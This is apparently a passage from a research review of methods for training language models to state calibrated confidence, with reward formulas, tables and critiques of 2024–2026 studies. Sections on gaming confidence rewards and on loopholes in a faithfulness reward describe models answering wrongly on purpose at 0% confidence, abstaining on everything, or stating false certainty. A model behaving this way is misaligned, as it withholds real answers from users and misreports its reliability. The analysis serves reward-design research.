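In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared RLVR with two other training methods on the same data, starting each from the same version of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. For multiple-choice and similar tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes". ECE was 0.163 at the start, 0.135 after GRPO (the RLVR method), 0.117 after direct preference optimization and 0.034 after imitation of example answers. GRPO slightly improved ECE and barely changed discrimination (0.806 before, 0.809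 after), although the abstract describes it as degrading the reliability of confidence. Their evidence that imitation repairs calibration is stronger than their evidence that further GRPO damages it.

The repair made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to search. Xie and colleagues built a system that searches for documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the imitation-trained model, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. A research agent with the starting model's confidence values would have little basis for deciding which facts to look up.

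### Why a reward of 1 or 0 does not encourage doubt

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that a reward based only on correctness ignores stated confidence, so it penalizes a confident error no more than a hesitant one. Stated confidence can therefore drift during training or stay as overconfident as it was.

Token probabilities are under more direct pressure. Suppose a model has to say whether its answers are correct, and in one class of cases that it can't tell apart, 60% of them are. If it says "Yes" with probability w, its expected reward is

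0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w

which is highest at w = 1. The reward favours saying "Yes" every time, so the probability of "Yes" no longer says anything about the 40% of cases in which the answer is wrong. Next-word prediction on the same cases has a different optimum. It maximises 0.6 log w + 0.4 log(1 − w), which is highest at w = 0.6, the true frequency. Xie and colleagues use this contrast to explain why imitation restored calibration in their experiment: reinforcement learning turns a slight advantage into near-certainty.

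### Subtracting a Brier score

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

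p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The expected reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with p = 0.6 looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
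|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching to an answer with p = 0.3 and honestly stating 30% would earn only 0.09.

On HotpotQA, which has the kind of question RLCR was trained on, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for RLVR. On the six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, less than half of RLVR's 0.46 but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. A report on an unfamiliar subject is closer to the second case.

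Damani and colleagues also tried leaving the RLVR model unchanged and training a second model to predict when the first was right. This approach can't reduce accuracy, and it did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. However, it requires running two large models, and the second model's scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.58 against 0.68 on the other datasets).

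In practice, methods of this type can reinforce only the confidence values that the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that if a model never writes "35%" during training, the reward cannot reinforce 35%, even when it would have earned more. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that a model they trained with RLCR stated only multiples of 10%, although the instructions allowed any number of decimal places.

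### How a model can game a confidence reward

If the reward measured only calibration, a model could earn the highest possible reward with useless answers. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated, so it has a perfect Brier score and earns the maximum reward of 0. An answer with probability p = 0.6 of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.24, because even a calibrated forecast has some squared error.

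Adding a correctness term prevents deliberate errors only if the term is large enough. Suppose the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score, and the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Giving that answer with honest confidence gets an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4 the average is −0.08, so a deliberate error with 0% confidence is better because its reward is zero. If the reward is instead correctness plus the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one at stated confidence q, deliberate errors are better whenever p is below about 0.65.

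Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards rule this out. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. In slightly different notation, their theorem requires

f′(q) = (1 − q)·w(q) and g′(q) = −q·w(q), with w(q) ≥ 0

and also that f is at least as large as g when q is close to 0.

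In the first line, a small increase in stated confidence raises the reward by (1 − q)·w if the answer is right and lowers it by q·w if it is wrong. When q equals the true probability p, the expected gain p(1 − p)·w and the expected loss (1 − p)p·w cancel, so stating more or less confidence does not raise the expected reward. The condition on f and g at low confidence keeps the reward from favoring a wrong answer. RLCR only just meets it, since both rewards are 0 at q = 0. With a doubled Brier score, a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails. Ordinary RLVR passes with w = 0, so it gives no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose or to be honest about confidence. If w is positive everywhere, honest confidence is the only optimum.

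Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training small models with different rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
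| Correctness − Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The theory predicts that a model will give up first on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reader might prefer that to a wrong answer on a hard question, but on DeepMath the model gave up on every problem, including ones it could often solve.

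The same doubled Brier score lowered accuracy by less than one point on the unmodified HotpotQA and on another mathematics dataset, BigMath. A reward that a model can game may therefore appear safe in one test and fail in another. This may be why Damani and colleagues, who also tried such rewards, reported no clear cases of gaming.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results either. One reward that meets them strictly, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under a reward, which training may not reach.

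RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, since the loss (q − p)² depends only on the size of the error. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that penalise one more than the other, and the models mostly shifted in the intended direction. A developer who thinks an overconfident literature review does more harm than an underconfident one could use a reward that penalises overconfidence more.

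### Logarithmic scores, thresholds and credit for abstaining

Several other methods use different formulas. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams. A method called TruthRL uses a fixed penalty, and Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, begin with partial credit for abstaining. In the table, q is the stated confidence, t is a threshold given in the question and c is a number between 0 and 1:

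| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | no separate reward |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | ln q | ln(1 − q) | no separate reward |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, threshold in the question | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |
| Arora and colleagues, starting point | 1 | 0 | c |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. At 100% the loss would be infinite, so *Rewarding Doubt* limits the range of q. *Rewarding Doubt* has no correctness term, and Tan and colleagues class it with methods that treat accuracy as secondary. When they used an unlimited logarithmic score to train answers and confidence together, accuracy fell to almost zero. The score is safer when training can change the confidence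 but not the answer, because the model then can't improve its score by answering badly.

TruthRL makes answering worthwhile for a model only when its confidence is above 50%. This threshold is fixed during training, so a user who needs 90% reliability would need a different model. A study by He and colleagues confirmed that a model trained this way abstained about equally often whatever reliability target they put in the question.

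Wu and colleagues designed **behavioural calibration** to remove that limit by stating the threshold in each question and adjusting the penalty for errors to match. Their first attempt failed. Qwen3-4B refused about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning a single strategy for many thresholds.

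He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If four of eight answers are wrong and four are abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the rewards become −1 and +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The size can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

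They removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the new Qwen3-4B model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still about nine points short of the 90% target.

Recall of facts improved less. On SimpleQA Verified, a larger model trained the same way missed its accuracy targets by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as after ordinary RLVR, but it gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more. He and colleagues point out that mistakes on such questions usually come from missing knowledge, which limits how well the model can separate questions it can answer from those it can't.

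RLCR's rewards can be derived from Wu and colleagues' second method. The model states a confidence q, and a user with threshold t accepts the answer only if q is at least t. Let an accepted right answer earn 2(1 − t), an accepted wrong answer −2t and a rejected answer 0, which keeps the same ratio between penalty and reward. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², which are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR can therefore be understood as training for users whose tolerance for error is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between none and total.

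On 100 very hard mathematics problems, this reward reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error to 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was slightly higher. Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 and much lower than the starting model's 0.82. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%.

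Giving a model partial credit c for abstaining should in theory lead it to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds c. Arora and colleagues found that training can instead collapse. With c = 0.4, a small Qwen3 model learned to abstain on every training problem. Early in training it solved few problems, so abstaining earned more reward than trying. Once it nearly always abstained, it made too few attempts to learn that some problems were worth trying.

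Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so a model that always abstains gets the worst possible value. Each question included an instruction that ranged from very optimistic to quite careful, and one model was trained with a different c for each instruction. On AIME problems, wrong answers fell from 79.1% of attempts under the most optimistic instruction to 8.9% under the most careful, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

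The logarithms also make the rule for when to answer less strict. If a model's attempts at a question succeed with probability p, the formula's value is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, up to a maximum of 1. At c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the model would answer in 40% of attempts, whereas under a strict threshold it would always abstain. GracefulRL avoids collapse but leads to some guesses that the original reward would have discouraged.

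### Whether honest confidence costs accuracy

In the 2026 conference version of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves calibration "with no loss in accuracy". Ma and colleagues argue that training for both goals at once trades one against the other. Five groups have now published accuracy figures for ordinary RLVR and for the RLCR reward on the same tasks:

| Experiment | Correctness only | RLCR reward |
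|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| He and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, eight tests | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| He and colleagues: Qwen3-30B, eight tests | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Tan and colleagues: Qwen 2.5 (3B), DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| Wu and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, very hard mathematics | 36.1% | 39.5% |

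The largest loss in accuracy, 3.9 points, depends partly on how the GRPO model was prompted. Ma and colleagues found that it scored 60.4% when asked only for an answer, but 57.4% when also asked for a confidence figure, as RLCR requires. The second prompt reduces the gap to 0.9 points. With that prompt, RLCR was better on three of the five tests and worse on the two AIME tests, by 7.2 and 4.2 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 7.2 points is about two problems. RLCR also had lower accuracy on all three programming tests, and on all five mathematics tests with the larger Qwen3-14B. RLCR therefore probably does reduce accuracy in their set-up, but by less than the 3.9-point gap suggests.

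The set-ups also differ in their starting models and tasks. Damani and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained, and much of the difficulty in their HotpotQA questions came from missing evidence. Ma and colleagues started with a post-trained model and tested it on competition mathematics, where long reasoning matters more. Learning to report that a paragraph is missing may be easier than learning to judge a long derivation while also learning to write better ones.

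Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the two goals conflict. If a model is overconfident, and its right answers tend to be its more confident ones, then making right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, while the calibration term pushes confidence down. The proof is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best final behaviour rather than how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues also treat accuracy as fixed when they work out the effect of the calibration term, although higher accuracy would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their proof identifies a possible conflict during training, but doesn't show that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

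Their remedy is to separate the two rewards, so that the correctness reward changes only the words of the solution and the confidence reward changes only the confidence figure. Average accuracy was 60.8%, no lower than GRPO's, and ECE was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3%.

The confidence reward they chose is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note. It penalises the distance between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the group's accuracy and the individual answer's mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 60% of a large group of answers is right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones minimises the average distance by stating 80%, not 60%. The measured calibration was still good, and developers could combine separate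 training with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

The models tested in these experiments usually lost at most a point or two of accuracy. They all had 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy a leading system would lose.

### Text without an answer key

Nearly every reward in these experiments requires a short answer that can be checked against a known correct one. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact string match, and the mathematics experiments used programs that compare final results. Tan and colleagues assume that an answer is either completely right or completely wrong, and leave partial credit to later work. The invented sentence about text-message reminders doesn't fit this scheme because it could be partly right. The reminders might reduce missed appointments by 18% instead of 38%, or the 38% might hold for only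 one clinic, and the meaning of "60% confident" depends on which of these the marker would accept.

A research text also makes many claims, and each needs its own confidence level. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to give these without grading each claim. The model divided a mathematical solution into steps and gave each a confidence, and the reward depended on how closely the combined confidence matched the grade for the final answer. For individual steps, using the lowest confidence as the combined figure worked better than multiplying them all. With multiplication, ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%, so a model can give a wrong solution a suitably low confidence while still giving every step too high a one. With the lowest figure, the model must give at least one step a low confidence. This raised discrimination between right and wrong steps, as judged by GPT-5,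 from 0.62 to 0.79, although the average calibration error was still 0.26.

The method relies on a final answer that depends on the steps before it. A literature review has no such answer, and a false claim in one paragraph may not affect the rest. Developers would need to grade individual claims, which at the scale of training requires an automated judge. Tan and colleagues describe one method of this kind, in which the model attaches a confidence to every sentence and receives a logarithmic reward that depends on whether the sentence is judged factually correct.

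A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only about the outcome that the grader records. If a grader accepts 90% of a certain kind of claim but only 60% are true, the model scores highest on average by giving 90% as its confidence. That figure would be a calibrated forecast of the grader's verdict, but readers would take it for the probability that the claim is true.

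## Preference training and the wording of uncertainty

Preference training works for text without an answer key because it needs only a judge's choice between two answers. That choice can depend on how sure each answer sounds, so the training can change how often a model writes "probably", even if nobody intended this.

### How a taste for a style reaches the model

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to maximise the sum, over all pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, of

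log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

This is the log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the judge's actual choice. Suppose the two answers in many pairs differ only in that one says "probably", and judges choose the plain answer 60% of the time. The sum is highest when the formula also gives the plain answer a 60% chance, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap accurately reflects the judges' preference, but unless they checked the claims, it gives no information about whether the hedges were warranted.

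Reinforcement learning can exaggerate the judges' preference for plain answers. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a reward gap of 0.41 and β = 0.1, the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one increase by a factor of about 58. A model that hedged half of its answers at the start would hedge fewer than 2% of them at the optimum. With β = 1 it would hedge 40%, which matches the judges' choices. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but a slight preference among judges can still become a strong tendency in the model. Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model, but it has the same theoretical optimum and therefore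 the same problem.

A reward model could learn to give "probably" a low score even if the judges don't dislike hedges. This could happen if weaker models wrote most of the hedged answers and the judges rejected those answers for their errors.

### Judges that penalise hedges and judges that reward them

The best-known evidence of a bias against hedges comes from models of 2023. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They asked for the capital of a country and scored openings such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the scores reflected only the wording. In a separate experiment, they showed 25 people similar openings and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up:

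| Wording | Average reward score | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's ...") | 4.03 | about 90% |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's ...") | 0.82 | about 90% |
| Hedged ("I think it's ...") | −1.86 | about 10% |

People treated a plain statement as a confident one. A model that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain even if it never writes "certainly".

The reward model was trained on four sets of comparisons, most of them made by people. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. The annotators thus slightly disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. About 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, which is a mild bias against hedging, whereas a reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording would correspond to choosing the plain answer 99.7%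 of the time. The unfinished test answers were probably unlike most of the training data, which may have widened the gap.

Zhou and colleagues also compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The pretrained version and the one trained on example answers wrote more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the preference-trained version wrote more emphatic phrases than hedges. This is fairly direct evidence that preference training changed the wording, although the versions may have differed in other ways. When the researchers asked nine models of the time to express their certainty, only 53% of the emphatic answers to four-option questions were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The wording was some guide to accuracy, but a much weaker one than a reader would assume.

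Misplaced confidence also had a lasting effect on readers. In a 50-question game, some participants saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and others saw five hedged right answers. The wording was reliable for the last 30 questions, but the first group averaged 86% on them, compared with 98% for the second. A reward that discourages hedging therefore encourages overconfidence, the error that people found harder to recover from.

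Preference labels from automated judges can instead favour hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, studied VLFeedback, a dataset in which language models had labelled the better answers to questions about images. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones, and "appears to be" was 1.85 times as common. After direct preference optimization on these pairs, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

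The preferred answers might simply have been better answers that also contained more hedges. To test the effect of wording, Liang and colleagues took 96 answers and changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be". They also added stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three judges gave the edited answers higher scores:

| Judge | Average score, before → after | Answers flagged as hallucinated, before → after |
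|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 → 2.58 | 56% → 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 → 2.35 | 63% → 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 → 2.29 | 64% → 60% |

The drops in the last column amount to one to three answers per judge. Because the edits combined hedges with stock phrases, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hedges. The higher scores also weren't necessarily a mistake, because the judges had flagged more than half of the original answers as hallucinated, and a hedged false claim misleads less than an unhedged one. When a hedge is added, a careful judge would raise the score of a false claim and lower the score of a true one. An average over all 96 answers can't show whether the judges did this.

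The two studies show that the direction of the bias can change with the judge. They used different tasks as well as different judges, so they don't establish that people in general dislike hedges or that language models in general like them. Neither study gives any sign that its judge rewarded hedges because they were warranted. Zhou and colleagues suggested training annotators to recognise the bias, and considered swapping the labels on some comparisons. Swapping labels could make a model hedge more often but wouldn't teach it which claims to hedge.

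### Calibrating a long text through its readers

A single confidence figure is of little use for a long text. The chance that every claim is true depends heavily on how many claims there are and how they are related. If the claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 35% for ten claims (0.9^10) and 4% for 30. If ten such claims are instead either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 90%. An average does not distinguish ten claims at 90% from nine that are certainly true and one that is certainly false.

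*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by what readers come to believe, which avoids having to score every phrase. Someone reads a model's text, is later asked a question on the subject, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The model is **linguistically calibrated** for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. For example, of all the answers to which readers of AI-written literature reviews give a 70% probability, about 70% should be right. The definition covers any wording, including percentages, hedges and lists of alternatives, but the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

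This provides a probability, so proper scoring rules can be applied to prose. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in two steps.

Summary distillation taught Llama to express confidence. The researchers turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph and sampled many paragraphs for each. A stronger model then merged these into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If one band appeared in 90% of the samples and another in 5%, the merged paragraph would give those percentages as the likelihoods. The researchers then trained Llama to write such paragraphs itself.

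**Decision-based reinforcement learning** rewarded paragraphs that led to good forecasts. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a reader assigned to the correct answer, so a forecast of 70% on the right answer received −0.36 and one of 10% received −2.30. Using people as readers during training would have been slow and expensive, so two language models simulated them. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other estimated the probability a reader would assign to each. A penalty applied if these probabilities didn't add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph could have received the maximum reward by leading the simulated reader to assign 100% to several answers at once.

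The table compares the result with a version of Llama that the researchers trained, also by reinforcement learning, only to give correct answers. Each cell shows accuracy and then ECE:

| Test | Trained for correctness | After summary distillation | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
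| School science | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedicine | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

In the first column, accuracy and ECE always add up to about 1, as they do when confidence is close to 100% in nearly every answer, right or wrong. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so their confidence came from the flat wording alone. Linguistic calibration cut ECE by about 70% for human readers without reducing accuracy, even though training used only simulated readers. The improvement was smaller on biomedical questions, which were very different from the trivia used in training.

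Two of the biomedical examples show how the new wording can hurt or help. When asked which gene is most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, the model trained for correctness gave the right answer, HEXA, without qualification. The calibrated model assigned only 70% to HEXA and 30% to another gene. When asked about the proteins that help amino acids activate a growth regulator called mTORC1, the first model gave a wrong answer, also without qualification. The calibrated model assigned 70% to a different wrong answer but listed the right one at 10%, so a reader would at least know it was a possibility.

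The biography test is the closest to a research text because it scores every factual claim in a paragraph. Band and colleagues attribute the model's higher accuracy on this test to its tendency to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. In one biography, the model wrote that it was certain a Formula One designer had made a "profound impact" on the sport. Such a claim may improve both accuracy and calibration scores while telling the reader very little. GPT-4, without any instruction to express uncertainty, had a slightly higher ECE (0.282), but 72% of its claims were true, compared with 47% for the calibrated Llama.

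The training reward depended on one question per paragraph, so it did not directly check the other claims. A literature review would need many questions about each passage, and someone would have to choose them. A claim that no question covered could still be overconfident.

### Wording that matches the model's own confidence

Another approach compares a model's wording with its own confidence instead of with the truth. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response **faithful** if it sounds as sure as the model is. (This has nothing to do with whether a citation is faithful to the way a claim was produced.) Their score is

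faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the response

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim after seeing only the response. Confidence is the share of the model's answers that do not contradict the claim when it is asked the same question 20 more times. Suppose a model states without hedging that reminders cut missed appointments by 38%, but 12 of the 20 new answers give a different figure. Decisiveness is close to 1 and confidence is 0.4, so faithfulness is about 0.4. If the model had used a hedge that readers took to mean 40%, decisiveness would match confidence and faithfulness would be 1.

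A faithful statement can be wrong. If a model repeats the same wrong figure in all 20 new answers, stating it without hedging is perfectly faithful. Stating a correct figure without hedging is unfaithful if the model gives that figure only half of the time. Faithful wording is calibrated only if the model's internal confidence is calibrated. If reinforcement learning had made a model overconfident, its faithful wording would be overconfident too.

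Comparing repeated answers also can't show whether the evidence is weak. A model may consistently recall that a paper reported a 38% reduction in a trial. If the trial was small and nobody has repeated it, readers still need a warning, but the faithfulness score doesn't reward adding one.

Yona and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini models on factual questions. They scored faithfulness, meaning how closely the certainty of an answer's wording matched the model's confidence, and averaged the score evenly over levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the range. Without special instructions, the models didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets. The models added some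 hedges, but often to answers they were confident in.

More capable models did not clearly do better. In tests from 2026 over ten sets of questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.51 and 0.59 on the same measure, even when told to hedge. The scores are low partly because the measure assigns 0.5 to any level of confidence that a model never shows. On a revised measure that covers only the range a model shows, they score 0.61 to 0.70.

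### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

These results and the revised measure come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The researchers, from Yale University and Google Research, tried to train models to be faithful. "Metacognitive" refers to a model's ability to judge its own performance. Their method first trains a model to attach an honest number to each sentence and then turns the numbers into words:

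1. **Learning the format.** The model trains on about 1,800 of its own answers. Each sentence carries a confidence figure calculated from how well it agrees with 20 other answers to the same question.
2. **Choosing questions.** The model answers a set of factual questions and rates, from 0 to 100, how well its wording matched its confidence. Training uses the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
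3. **Rewarding faithful numbers.** The model writes 32 answers to each question. The main part of the reward, with a weight of 12, is 1 minus the squared gap between stated and measured confidence, averaged over sentences. Correctness and ordinary calibration have a weight of 1 each, and two format checks have a weight of 3 each.
4. **Judging its own performance.** For each answer, the model predicts how faithful its figures are, from 0 to 1. The program compares this prediction, P, with the actual share of sentences whose figure was within 0.10 of the measured confidence, A, and calculates Z = 1 − (P − A)².
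5. **Adjusting the training signal.** If an answer is more faithful than the average for its group, the program multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z. It leaves other answers unchanged.
6. **Turning numbers into words.** A separate language model rewrites each sentence with a hedge that matches its number, in a style the user can choose.

Suppose two answers each have a faithfulness advantage of 0.50, and 80% of the sentences in each are faithful. For one, the model predicted 90%, so Z is 0.99 and the advantage becomes about 1.00. For the other, it predicted 20%, so Z is 0.64 and the advantage becomes 0.82. Training reinforces both answers, but more strongly the one whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately.

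The table gives averages over ten sets of questions. The Brier score here compares the model's measured confidence with whether its answers were right:

| Model and stage | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
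| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure is for Qwen, which ordinary training left slightly less faithful than before. For Llama, the improvement was 9%. Llama became better at reporting its confidence, but its Brier score was worse than after ordinary training, meaning that its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

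Much of Llama's improvement came from step 1, which alone raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.72. The reinforcement learning used only one set of questions, but step 1 used 200 examples from each of the ten tasks in the final test, so the finding that the method works on unfamiliar tasks needs qualifying.

The researchers also found that Z increased during training, and took this as evidence that the models had become better at judging themselves. But Z could have increased without any such improvement. If a model always predicts 90% faithfulness and its actual faithfulness rises from 40% to 80%, Z rises from 0.75 to 0.99. A stronger test would be whether the model predicts higher faithfulness for its more faithful answers than for its less faithful ones.

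Rewarding self-judgment directly would be easier to game. A model could attach bad confidence figures to its sentences, predict that they were bad, and earn the full reward for the prediction. Liu and colleagues tried several such rewards on Llama. The most faithful version scored 0.83 for faithfulness, slightly above the multiplier's 0.80 in the same set-up, but its accuracy was only 22%, compared with 41% for the multiplier.

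The main reward has a loophole as well, because the model influences both numbers being compared. The model could become more faithful by giving the same answer every time and stating 100% confidence, whether or not the answer was true. Only the correctness and calibration terms discourage this, and their combined weight is a sixth of the faithfulness term's. Accuracy didn't fall in these experiments, so the models don't seem to have exploited the loophole much, though longer training might give them more opportunity to do so.

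Faithfulness remained at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen after the rewriting step. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both inserted the hedges and rated how sure the finished sentences sounded. Results were similar when other models did the rewriting, but Gemini was still the judge, and human readers might have interpreted the hedges differently. Three graduate students who compared 120 responses preferred the new wording to an earlier method's at least 95% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

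### What readers take a hedge to mean

Several of these measurements depend on a table that converts hedges to probabilities. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, for example, a language model used a short list from a human study to help it assign confidence values to phrases in the biographies. Such tables usually give one number per phrase, although readers can disagree about what the phrase means.

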